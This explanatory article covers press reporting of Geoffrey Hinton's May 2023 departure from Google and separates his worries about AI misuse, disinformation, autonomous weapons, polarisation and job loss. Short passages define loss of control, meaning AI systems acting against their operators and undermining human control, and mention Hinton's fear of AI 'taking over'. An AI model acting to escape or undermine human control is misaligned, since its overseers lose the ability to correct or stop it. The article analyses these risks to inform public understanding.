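# Press coverage of Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 and his separate worries about AI

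## Hinton's departure from Google and the article that announced it

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks, systems that learn from data, underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that he had left Google after a decade there to speak freely about the risks of AI. In interviews over the next four weeks, he warned of malicious users, a public unable to tell what is true, lost jobs, and AI systems that take control away from people. Much of the coverage reported these dangers as one warning, although they have different causes and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

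### Career

Hinton began working on neural networks in 1972, as a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in them. A neural network is made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections to improve the network's answers, so nobody has to write rules for the task. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper that popularised backpropagation, a method for working out how much each connection contributed to an error and which way to change it.

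Hinton was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. He left for Canada because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, which then paid for most AI research in the United States, according to Cade Metz, the *Times* reporter who broke the story of his resignation. Hinton's opposition to what he calls "robot soldiers" is therefore much older than his other worries about AI. In 2017 he called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

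In 2012, Hinton and two of his graduate students at the University of Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a neural network that learned from thousands of photographs to identify common objects such as flowers, dogs and cars. This work made neural networks an industry. Google bought their company for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google part-time for the next ten years, ending as a vice president and engineering fellow. Sutskever later became chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Reporters in May 2023 introduced him by that award and by his nickname, "the godfather of AI", as he did not receive the Nobel Prize in Physics, which he shared with John Hopfield, until 2024.

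Joshua Rothman, who profiled Hinton for *The New Yorker*, said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that Hinton owed his standing to having kept working on the technology when nobody thought it would work, and to having been proved right. Hinton's alarm also reached people well outside computer science. Bobby Allyn (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, played a clip of the rapper Snoop Dogg telling a conference in Beverly Hills that "the old dude that created AI" thought it was not safe.

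### The spring of 2023 and the pause letter

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4, a more powerful large language model, in March 2023. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. CNN reported that in early tests and a company demonstration, people used GPT-4 to draft lawsuits, pass standardised exams and build a working website from a hand-drawn sketch. Meanwhile, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google hurried to respond.

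That same month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Elon Musk backs, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter listed propaganda, extreme automation of jobs, human obsolescence and a society-wide loss of control, so these risks were already being grouped together before Hinton's interviews. More than 1,000 people, including Bengio, signed at first, and the total eventually passed 30,000. Within days, 19 current and former leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, released their own letter of warning.

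Hinton signed neither letter. Metz reported this in the same sentence as Hinton's remark that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had quit, which makes his job look like the reason. Hinton's other interviews suggest that he would have declined anyway. He told the BBC, in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, that he expected AI to bring many more benefits than risks in the shorter term and did not think people should stop developing it. If everybody in the United States stopped, he said, "China would just get a big lead". He gave NPR the same argument about China, and Allyn reported that the letter calling for a pause had made no sense to him. He had no general objection to signing public statements, and on 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement that called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority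 but did not ask for a pause.

### The *Times* article and the interviews that followed

Hinton told Google in April that he was resigning, and on Thursday 27 April he spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company. Metz interviewed him that week in the dining room of his Toronto home. The article appeared the following Monday as "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead".

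Metz set out the dangers that worried Hinton roughly in the order Hinton expected them. The "immediate concern" was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". Hinton also worried that AI would in time upend the job market. Chatbots then mostly helped people do their jobs, but Metz wrote that they might take over routine tasks from workers such as translators, paralegals and personal assistants. Hinton saw a threat to humanity "down the road", because AI systems often learn unexpected behaviour from the data they analyse, and because people were beginning to let them run computer code that the systems had written. Metz included Hinton's fear of autonomous weapons in this last group. Other outlets most readily quoted Hinton's sentence about how hard it is to stop "bad actors" from using AI "for bad things",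 which appears outside this sequence, much nearer the top of the article.

Hinton then gave what Time later called a "flurry of interviews". The main ones, with the *Times* article at their head, were these:

- 1 May: *The New York Times* published Metz's article.
- 1 May: Ben Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, met Hinton for *The Spectator* ten minutes after the *Times* announcement; the interview ran in the issue of 6 May.
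- 2 May at the latest: Hinton spoke to the BBC about a "nightmare scenario", a phrase that Chloe Taylor (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*, put into a *Fortune* headline that morning.
- 3 May: he spoke at EmTech Digital, a conference that *MIT Technology Review* hosts, as Sara Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reported.
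- 4 May at the latest: he told *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would surpass people, a remark that Fortune (2023) carried on that date.
- 5 May: he talked to Geoff Bennett in PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023).
- 27 May: NPR first broadcast its interview, which Allyn (2023), in *"The godfather of AI" warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, presented.
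- 28 May: NPR ran Allyn's report again, with a different host.

### Words for the different dangers

Since 2023 researchers and governments have settled on a rough vocabulary for distinguishing such worries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It is the second edition of an assessment that governments started at a 2023 summit in Britain, and Hinton is one of its senior advisers. It came out on 3 February 2026, going by the date on PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

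Malicious use, or misuse, is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system that works as they intend. Hinton's "bad actor" is a person, group or state that would do this. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks, weapons and disinformation, which is false content that people spread to deceive. Many reporters in May 2023 instead wrote "misinformation", which also covers falsehoods that people spread in good faith.

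Loss of control is a type of malfunction in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot stop it. Hinton usually speaks of AI "taking over". Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They argue that a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. Writers have since extended the phrase to particular events. Ben Linford (2026), in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*, used it for 80 incidents over which California sued OpenAI in November 2026.

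Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue. Loss of control is more likely with a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with those of its developers, its users or society. Alignment does much less to prevent misuse, because a system that faithfully follows its user's intentions could help a criminal. The two risks can overlap, since, as Bengio and colleagues point out, somebody could deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control.

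They classify job losses as a systemic risk, meaning one that comes from the widespread use of AI across the economy and can occur without malicious intent or a malfunction. The three worries Metz listed therefore fall into three different categories, as long as someone spreads the false content deliberately.

Existential risk has no entry in their glossary. It usually means a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The term describes how bad an outcome would be, without specifying its cause. When Hinton discusses existential risk, he talks most about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think loss of control could end in extinction, while others find that implausible. Misuse could in principle lead to the same outcome.

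### Why he left

One of Hinton's reasons for leaving Google was his age. He told the BBC, "I'm 75, so it's time to retire." According to Brown, he cited his age again at EmTech Digital, along with a change of mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

Hinton had long assumed that computer models were inferior to the brain, and he had built them partly to learn how the brain works. By May 2023 he thought that they worked in a different way, which might in some respects be better. He told the EmTech audience that a large language model has far fewer connections than a brain, yet holds about a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. Developers can also run many copies of a model on different machines. Because the copies share the same connection strengths, whatever one learns can pass to all the others at once, whereas people have to teach each other slowly,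 in words. He asked the BBC's audience to imagine 10,000 people who each automatically knew whatever any of them had learnt.

Hinton's accounts of what changed his mind differ slightly. Metz dated the change to 2022, when Google and OpenAI began building systems using much larger amounts of data. In a question-and-answer exchange that the blogger paserbyp (2023) posted on 6 May, Hinton placed it in "the last few months" and named the performance of GPT-4 as one cause. Allyn reported that Hinton was unsettled when a chatbot he was testing at Google appeared to understand a joke. These accounts are compatible if the change was gradual. Hinton had expected AI with greater general intelligence than a person to be 30 to 50 years away, but he now told NPR that it might be only five. In a 2021 commencement address at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, quoted by CNN, he had called robots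 taking over "a very long way off" and autonomous weapons the more terrifying prospect.

Hinton also wanted to talk about AI without weighing the effect on Google, whether he was praising the company or criticising it. He told the BBC that he had good things to say about Google and that they would be "more credible if I don't work for Google". He had already spoken publicly while at the company, in the 2021 speech and again in March 2023, when he told the American network CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. Leaving meant he no longer had to consider Google each time he spoke, which is a smaller change than some outlets suggested with the phrase "now free to speak".

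### The dispute over his motive

Metz wrote that Hinton had quit so he could "freely speak out about the risks of A.I.", which is close to Hinton's own account. But Metz also described him as joining "a growing chorus of critics" who accused the big technology companies of racing toward danger, and mentioned that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google before resigning. A reader could easily conclude from this that Hinton had left to attack his old employer.

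Hinton drew that conclusion from the article himself and objected on Twitter the same day. Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google", he wrote. He said he had left to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". CNN and DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) both quoted from the tweet.

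Hinton softened his complaint considerably in two further tweets, which the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction reproduced. "Maybe I over-reacted," he wrote. He had thought the article "could easily be interpreted" as giving him a motive he did not have. He also replied to a claim that the *Times* was "garbage", saying that it was definitely not, that it had great reporters, and that he had been "just correcting a nuance".

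Metz's article differed slightly from Hinton's tweet. Metz never stated that Hinton had left to criticise Google, and he reported Hinton's view that the company had been a "proper steward" of the technology. But he limited that praise with the words "until last year", and Hinton's tweet did not. At EmTech two days later, Hinton still said that Google had done nothing wrong, and he attributed the race between companies to capitalism and international competition.

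*Warnings from AI's 'godfather' should have come sooner*, a commentary that ran in HeraldNet, treated the tweet as a telling sign of Hinton's care for Google's reputation. It argued that his concerns were sensible but would have done more good several years earlier, when researchers without a retirement to fall back on were raising the same alarm. This criticism has some force for harms that were already visible, but less for the fear of an AI takeover, since Hinton said he did not think that danger was close until 2022 or 2023.

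Hinton also objected to how the article described his regret. Metz had written that "a part of him" regretted his life's work. *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*, in Smithsonian Magazine, reported that he "partly regrets" it, but the BBC reported that he regretted his work, with no qualifier. In the exchange that paserbyp posted, Hinton complained that the *Times* reporter had "tried very hard" to get him to say he had regrets. He said he had eventually conceded that he might have "slight regrets", and that this was reported as regrets, without the word "slight". He did not think he had made bad decisions in his research.

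Hinton's two corrections were about why he had left and how much regret he felt. He did not use either one to dispute the worries that Metz attributed to him or the order in which Metz gave them. He had read the article closely enough to object to an implication, so his silence about the rest is some evidence that he accepted it, though he may have had other reasons for leaving an incomplete summary uncorrected. His own tweet mentioned only "the dangers of AI" and did not separate them.

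## Bad actors and disinformation: harm that people do with AI

Two of the dangers Hinton described in May 2023 come from what people do with AI. He worried about "bad actors" and about the average person no longer being able to tell what is true. These worries overlap when, for example, someone publishes fake videos to swing an election. But bad actors could also use AI for other harms, such as theft or war, and people could lose the ability to tell what is true because of someone who meant no harm.

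Disinformation falls under both worries because it is deliberate by definition, so making it with AI is misuse. The flood of false content that Hinton described to Metz was broader, since it could build up from millions of small contributions by people who didn't mean to deceive anyone.

### Cases that separate the two worries

Suppose a government uses AI to make hundreds of fake videos of a candidate in another country and publishes them the week before an election. This is a misuse of AI, and the videos are disinformation. The videos may mislead some voters, and voters who learn that fakes are circulating may also stop believing genuine footage.

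A criminal who clones a woman's voice and phones her father to ask for money is also a bad actor, but the call deceives only one person. The father may lose his savings, but nobody else is misinformed. Axios' *AI experts warn of looming catastrophes* (2023), published the day after Hinton's resignation became public, listed cyberattacks, scams using the faked voices of friends and relatives, and disinformation separately. If such calls became common enough, people might stop trusting the telephone, but the criminal gains nothing from that and would probably prefer that they kept trusting it.

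A hotel owner might ask a chatbot for a page about local walks and publish it without noticing that one of the footpaths does not exist. The owner does not intend to deceive anyone. If a large part of the web consisted of pages like that, people would struggle to find out what is true, and the police would have no bad actor to pursue.

Progress in AI affects these cases differently. A more accurate chatbot would invent fewer footpaths, but it would also help a government write better propaganda. An AI company could hinder the criminal by refusing to clone voices without their owners' consent, but this would not affect the hotel.

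### Whom Hinton had in mind

Hinton told Metz that he could not see an easy way to keep "bad actors" from doing "bad things" with AI. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) had part of that remark in its headline, and The Christian Science Monitor ran an Associated Press story, *Heed the warning signs?*, under a headline about "misuse". Hinton did not specify in that remark who the actors were or what they would do. When the BBC asked him to elaborate, he imagined Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to set their own subgoals (intermediate steps toward a larger goal), a scenario that also involves loss of control.

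Hinton was more specific with *MIT Technology Review*. Nguyen's *'Godfather of AI' warns that 'bad actors like Putin or DeSantis' could…* reports that he said many of the people who want these tools are "bad actors like Putin or DeSantis", who would use them for "winning wars or manipulating electorates". Ron DeSantis was then the governor of Florida. Hinton declined to say more when Insider, which published Nguyen's article, contacted him.

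Hinton's pairing of Putin with DeSantis shows how far the label "bad actor" depends on political judgement. Most of Hinton's audience would have accepted it for Putin, who was waging an invasion, but many of the Floridians who had voted for DeSantis would not have accepted it for him, and Hinton's remark included no evidence that DeSantis was planning anything with AI. A law against misuse would therefore have to prohibit particular acts, such as publishing a fake recording of an opponent, regardless of who commits them.

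Hinton had worries of this kind before 2023. Lazarus's interview with him, which also appeared in The Spectator as *'We may be history'* (2023), described his earlier qualms as about the uses of AI, not its fundamentals. He had opposed autonomous weapons and worried that AI would help bad actors such as Putin to "pump out fake news".

Hinton later listed many more kinds of misuse. In his speech at the Nobel banquet in December 2024, printed in full in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits"*, he mentioned mass surveillance by authoritarian governments, phishing by criminals, new viruses and lethal weapons. He did not mention fake videos or a public unable to tell what is true. In June 2025 he told Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, that misuse accounted for "most of the risks and all of the short term risks" (transcript in The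 Singju Post's *Godfather of AI*, 2025).

Hinton told Bartlett that a government would have reasons to hesitate before releasing an engineered virus, because other governments might retaliate and the virus might spread to its own people. A small cult that could raise a few million dollars, or "one crazy guy with a grudge", might not care about either risk. Threats of retaliation may therefore not deter a cult, and the better protection is probably to keep it from getting the help it would need to make a virus.

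### Manipulating elections

Hinton's account of how AI could corrupt an election changed between 2023 and 2025. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), a television interview of 9 May 2023, he talked about fake videos good enough to manipulate the electorate. In June 2025 he talked about targeted advertising. He told Bartlett that somebody who wanted to corrupt an election would gather as much data as possible about every voter and have an AI system write messages that each of them would find convincing, such as ones telling them not to vote.

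A message like that can work without any false statements. It could accurately remind a disillusioned voter of every promise a candidate has broken. Hinton would still call the sender a bad actor, but rules against fake content would not apply.

He also believed that fake news had already affected important votes. On PBS he called it "fairly clear" that organisations like the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had influenced the Brexit referendum in this way, and "very clear" that people had manipulated Facebook to influence the American election of 2016. He offered no measurements for either claim. Such effects are hard to measure because researchers have to estimate how people would have voted otherwise, which they can't do by counting fake posts. Both votes took place six years before ChatGPT's release. If Hinton was right, people could already manipulate elections without a chatbot,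 and the question is how much AI adds by making fakes cheaper and messages more personal.

### Fraud and cyberattacks

In May 2023, the month Hinton left Google, Axios reported that criminals were already using cloned voices in scams. It also reported that the biggest near-term worry of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was a massive expansion of cyberattacks.

By 2025, scammers had copied Bartlett's voice and mannerisms for a paid advertisement on Meta's platforms that promoted a cryptocurrency Ponzi scheme. He spent weeks asking Meta to take it down, but each time the company removed one copy, another appeared. People who had lost money wrote to him, some of them angry because they thought he had recommended the scheme. One victim's account is little evidence of how common such fraud is, but it shows why removing fakes one at a time is a poor defence when a new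 one costs almost nothing to make.

Hinton told Bartlett that cyberattacks had increased by "about a factor of 12" between 2023 and 2024, "probably" because large language models make phishing easier. Phishing means tricking people into handing over money or login details, often with a message that seems to come from somebody they know. He named no source for the number. He divided his family's savings among three Canadian banks in case an attack brought one of them down.

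Hinton also expected AI to help attackers find weaknesses in software. He told Bartlett that a system can search 100 million lines of code for known weaknesses, and that some well-informed people believed that by 2030 AI might be inventing kinds of attack no person had thought of. Defenders can search their own code the same way, so the advantage depends partly on whether they repair a weakness before an attacker uses it.

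### Robot soldiers and a treaty

Hinton counted the builders of autonomous weapons among the bad actors. According to Brown, he spoke at EmTech Digital of "bad actors who want to build robot soldiers that kill people". He made a related point about governments in the NewsHour interview of 5 May, which Bennett and Cuevas published as a transcript titled *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*. He said that many of the organisations developing AI are defence departments, and that some of them would like to build in a rule to "kill people of a particular kind".

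Hinton was worried about robot weapons that do exactly what their makers want. He disagreed with Bartlett, who suggested in 2025 that the danger was that they might malfunction. When a powerful country invades a weaker one with human soldiers, some come home in body bags, and their relatives and neighbours may turn against the war, as Americans did over Vietnam. Destroyed robots would cause much less protest, and the companies that make them would be glad to sell replacements. Hinton therefore expected big countries to invade small ones more often, even if the robots were no smarter than people.

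Autonomous weapons might also help a small country defend itself, especially if they are cheap. Hinton told Bartlett about a friend's drone that cost less than £200 and could follow him through a wood from about two metres away. If defenders can buy thousands of armed machines like that, an invasion could cost the attacker more, at least in equipment. Hinton's point about public protest would still hold, because the attacker would be losing machines and not soldiers.

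By some definitions, "truly autonomous weapons" already existed when Metz reported that Hinton feared their future arrival. In Issues in Science and Technology (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell defined autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can attack objects and people without further human intervention. He wrote that armed forces were already using them in some conflicts and that more than a dozen nations were developing highly capable versions. In 2025, Hinton thought that countries could already make such weapons and that all the big defence departments were probably doing so.

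In May 2023, Hinton suggested that an international agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 might be a good first step towards rules on weaponised AI, as Hamilton (2023) reported in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than humans*. Hamilton added that investigators had found that Syria likely attacked civilians with chlorine and sarin in 2017 and 2018 despite the convention.

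The Syrian attacks are a weaker objection to arms control than they seem. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats success in arms control as a matter of degree. Even the most effective agreements have violators, and others, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, work for a time and then collapse, but partial success can reduce the suffering of civilians and soldiers. By that standard, the attacks should be compared with what governments would have done without a convention.

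Verification is a more serious difficulty. Hinton told Metz that, unlike with nuclear weapons, there is no way of knowing whether companies or countries are working on AI in secret. He was talking about regulating the AI race in general, but the point also applies to weapons. Much of what makes a drone autonomous is software, so an inspector might see nothing unusual from the outside.

Governments also have to want a treaty. The United Nations had been discussing one on autonomous weapons since 2014, and by 2022 only 30 countries had declared support, according to Russell. On PBS, Hinton said he expected countries to cooperate against an AI takeover, which would be bad for all of them, but found it "more difficult to see" how they would cooperate against the other threats. A country that is good at making robot soldiers has something to lose from a ban. By 2025 he sounded more pessimistic.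 He told Bartlett that no country that sells weapons would want to stop, and complained that the European Union's AI rules exempt military uses.

### A public that cannot tell what is true

Hinton separated fake content from the other dangers of AI. On PBS he said that AI might make it impossible to know what is true "by having so many fakes out there", and added, "That's a different danger." He proposed treating fakes like counterfeit money. It is a serious crime to print counterfeit money and also a crime to knowingly pass it on, and he wanted similar laws for fake videos, voices and images, with ten years in prison for anyone who produces a video with AI and does not label it. He had discussed the idea with the American senator Bernie Sanders, who he said liked it.

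One strength of this proposal is that a prosecutor would not have to prove an intention to deceive, only that somebody had made a video with AI and left off the label. The law would therefore cover careless people as well as propagandists. Ten years in prison seems a harsh penalty for carelessness, though, and a propagandist in another country could ignore the law. The rule against passing on fakes would help a little, because it would apply to people within the country who knowingly spread foreign ones.

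The comparison with money fails because no single authority issues all genuine videos the way a central bank issues all genuine notes. Viewers can learn from a "made with AI" label where a video came from, but not whether to believe it. An AI-generated animation of how a vaccine works may be accurate, and a politician can lie in front of an ordinary camera.

Hinton also saw problems with the law. He said on PBS that governments would have to pass it, and "some politicians would like to lose democracy". Arab News' *'Godfather of AI' urges governments to stop machine takeover of society* (2023) reported that at a conference in Toronto that June, he again called for marking "everything that is fake as fake", but said he did not know whether it was technically possible.

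Researchers have found unlabelled AI text hard to detect. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested several detectors and had to correct for the errors of the ones they used. One detector they used caught only about 15% of the machine-written text in languages other than English, so they ran it only on English pages. Text detectors are a different technology from labels on videos, but a labelling law needs some way to catch people who leave the label off.

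### How much of the flood has arrived

Machine-made text is already spreading widely on the web, as Hinton predicted. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from snapshots of the public web taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimated that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

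AI text was least common on the sites that other important sites link to most. It appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, a few hundred domains that include the Internet Archive and the European Union, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom group. The less connected sites belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor. The researchers did not study anyone's motives, but sites like these seem more likely to contain mistakes like the hotel owner's than state propaganda.

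These figures measure how much text AI has written or edited, and a page counts even if its owner only used a chatbot to tidy up the grammar. Finding out whether the web has become less truthful requires checking the claims. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) did this for a sample of websites published between 2022 and 2025. By mid-2025 AI had written or helped to write roughly 35% of new sites, but the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the increase had reduced factual accuracy. FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) quoted both results, and its author found the accuracy result more surprising.

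That result goes against Hinton's prediction, but it rests on a small test. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* pointed out that the fact-checkers covered only about 250 websites, while the full study drew on roughly 10,000 addresses a month for 33 months. An AI model chose which claims the fact-checkers saw, and they could catch only clearly false statements, so a vague or misleading page would have passed. The test makes a collapse in accuracy unlikely, at least for ordinary websites up to 2025, but it could easily have missed a modest decline.

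The public was much more pessimistic. About three-quarters of the people the researchers surveyed leaned towards agreeing that they were seeing false information more often as AI content spread. They may have noticed something the fact-checkers missed, or they may have been thinking of social media, which a sample of websites does not capture. Even if they were wrong, what Hinton feared would have partly come true, because people who expect to be deceived will also doubt things that are true.

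Both groups of researchers studied text, so their results cannot show how well people cope with fake videos, voices and images, which were the main subject of Hinton's proposed law.

### Content that makes people indignant

Hinton also warned that AI was dividing people. In the list of risks he gave to Bennett and Cuevas, he included "encouraging polarization by getting people to click on things that make them indignant" separately from fake news. This danger comes from algorithms much older than ChatGPT, which decide what people see on services like YouTube and Facebook. The companies earn money from advertising, so they want clicks, and Hinton told Bartlett that people click on things that make them feel angry and righteous. He said that he himself would immediately click on a video of Donald Trump doing something crazy.

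Hinton included these echo chambers in a list of "risks from bad human actors using AI" that he gave Bartlett, but they do not fit that description well. By his own account, the companies are pursuing profit, and the division is a side effect. The companies do not need false content either, because a real video of Trump would serve just as well as a fake one. Labels on AI-generated videos would therefore do nothing to reduce the division. Hinton wanted regulation that would stop companies from profiting by showing people more and more extreme material.

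Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated text was making the web more cheerful in tone. This probably does not count against the worry, because an algorithm that promotes indignant content can still find plenty of it to show people.

Polarisation, like the flood of fakes, makes people lose a common picture of the world. Hinton told Bartlett that he had "almost no shared reality" with people who watch Fox News. He had noticed a milder form of the problem on his own phone, where about three-quarters of the stories in his news feed were about AI. He found it very hard to know whether the whole world was talking about AI or just his feed.

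## Job loss: harm without a wrongdoer

The job losses Hinton worries about, like the polarisation, would come from companies pursuing profit. They could happen without a bad actor or an AI system that disobeys. If an insurer buys a chatbot to answer customers' letters and then lays off half its clerks, the insurer has deceived nobody and the chatbot is working as intended.

Safeguards against the other dangers therefore do little for the clerks, because a chatbot that refuses to help criminals can still answer letters. Better alignment could even speed up the job losses, because an employer can hand more work to a system that reliably follows instructions. A ban would also have a downside, since customers may be getting quicker answers and lower premiums. The clerks need new jobs or a share of the money the insurer has saved.

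### The argument in May 2023

Hinton made the argument in two parts, to two interviewers. In the first part, he told Metz that chatbots complemented workers for now but might later replace some of them, such as paralegals and translators. He said that AI "takes away the drudge work" and could take away more than that.

Losing the drudge work is good for a worker who has enough other work to do. A paralegal who can leave software to search thousands of documents for a name can spend the day interviewing witnesses. But if the firm employs three paralegals and has only enough witnesses to keep one busy, the software that helps one of them will put the other two out of work.

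Hinton added the second part on 5 May, in a broadcast interview with Geoff Bennett that Bennett and Cuevas published as a transcript. He listed "putting people out of work" as a separate risk. He said a great increase in productivity, or output per hour of work, ought to help everybody, but "it might just help the rich".

Hinton was therefore worried about both how many jobs would remain and who would get the gains. A government could prevent much of the harm by sharing the gains widely enough, even if it saved no jobs. People could still be worse off if everyone who lost a job found another, because the new jobs might pay less.

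### How output can rise while wages fall

Suppose that a country's translation agencies employ 100 translators, who each translate 1,000 pages a year. With AI, each can translate 2,500. The agencies cut their prices and sell 50% more pages, but they now need only 60 translators. Because the other 40 are looking for work, the agencies can also pay less. Leaving out costs other than salaries and AI, the invented figures might look like this:

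| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pages translated | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Price per page | £60 | £50 |
| Translators employed | 100 | 60 |
| Salary | £40,000 | £32,000 |
| Total salaries | £4 million | £1.92 million |
| Cost of AI | none | £0.5 million |
| Left for the owners | £2 million | £5.08 million |

Now suppose that all 40 translators who lost their jobs find work elsewhere at £25,000. Unemployment has not risen, but the original 100 workers together earn £2.92 million, £1.08 million less than before, while the owners make £3.08 million more. A £1.08 million tax on the owners could fully compensate the workers and still leave the owners £2 million better off than they were before AI. In that sense productivity could help everybody, as Hinton said it should, but nothing in the market makes the owners compensate the workers.

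The result depends on the numbers. If competition between agencies pushed the price lower, more of the gain would go to customers. If customers wanted 250,000 pages, the agencies would need all 100 translators.

Hinton made the same point about demand with two real jobs when he spoke to Bartlett in June 2025. His niece answered letters of complaint to a health service. A chatbot cut her time on each letter from 25 minutes to five, so he reasoned that the service needed only a fifth as many people like her. Faster replies would not lead people to write five times as many complaints, but people would gladly use more health care. Hinton called demand for health care "much more elastic", as Fortune (2025) reported, and said that if doctors became five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much care.

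### What Hinton said later and what he proposed

Headlines in May 2023 rarely mentioned jobs, but Hinton kept returning to the subject. In October 2023, he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he feared a whole class of people would find themselves unemployed. That month, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) described jobs as Hinton's biggest worry "right now".

Hinton's main proposal was a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to every citizen. In May 2024 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that he had recommended it to officials in Downing Street. He expected AI to make the country richer, but thought the money would go to the rich instead of the people who lost their jobs. At the Nobel banquet that December, he said higher productivity would be a wonderful advance for humanity if people could share the benefits equally.

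By June 2025 he thought a basic income would not be enough. He told Bartlett that it would stop people from starving, but that many people's dignity depends on their job. A payment could replace the lost income of the 40 translators who lost their jobs in the example above, but it would not give them back the work they had trained for.

His forecasts also became more drastic. CP24's *'Godfather of AI' says intellectually mundane jobs will disappear* (2025) quoted him saying that "for mundane intellectual labour, AI will replace everyone". He told Bartlett that he would be "terrified" to work in a call centre. According to Entrepreneur, he recommended plumbing because AI would take a long time to match people at physical work.

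Hinton usually blamed the economic system for job losses. In September 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would create "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits", and said this was the fault of capitalism, not AI. The next month he said on Bloomberg Television that, apart from charging for chatbots, the obvious way to make money from AI investments was to replace workers with something cheaper (Ma, 2025). In December *Fortune* (2025) described him as increasingly vocal about companies that put short-term profits ahead of scientific progress.

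That criticizes the companies, but it differs from calling them bad actors, and he seems to have made that distinction. According to *辛顿说失业是AI巨头赚钱的副作用，这是真的吗？* (新品实验室, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina Finance that credits a report by InfoQ, he said in November 2026 that he did not think the leaders of AI companies intended to cause mass unemployment. He thought it would be an unintended result of their trying to make enormous profits. An AI-generated summary is weak evidence for his exact words, though the remarks are consistent with what he had said the year before.

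### American jobs and wages in late 2026

Three and a half years after Hinton left Google, the United States did not have mass unemployment. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026. But hiring had stalled. The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected it to gain about 90,000. Unemployment fell anyway because about 178,000 people left the labour force, and the official rate excludes people who are not looking for work.

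Economists read these figures differently. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers could not add many jobs because most people who wanted one already had one. Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research was more cautious in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). He said job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which by most estimates was enough to keep unemployment from rising when there was almost no net immigration. If he is right, slow hiring is weak evidence that AI is taking jobs, because the country needs fewer new jobs than it used to.

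Wages bear more directly on Hinton's worry about who benefits. Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by about 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought slightly less than before. This fits his argument, but ordinary inflation, which Americans had been struggling with for about five years, could also explain it. A better test would be whether workers' share of national income is falling, and whether it is falling fastest where companies use AI most.

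Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count leaves out companies that froze hiring or did not replace people who left, so it could be far below the number of jobs lost to AI.

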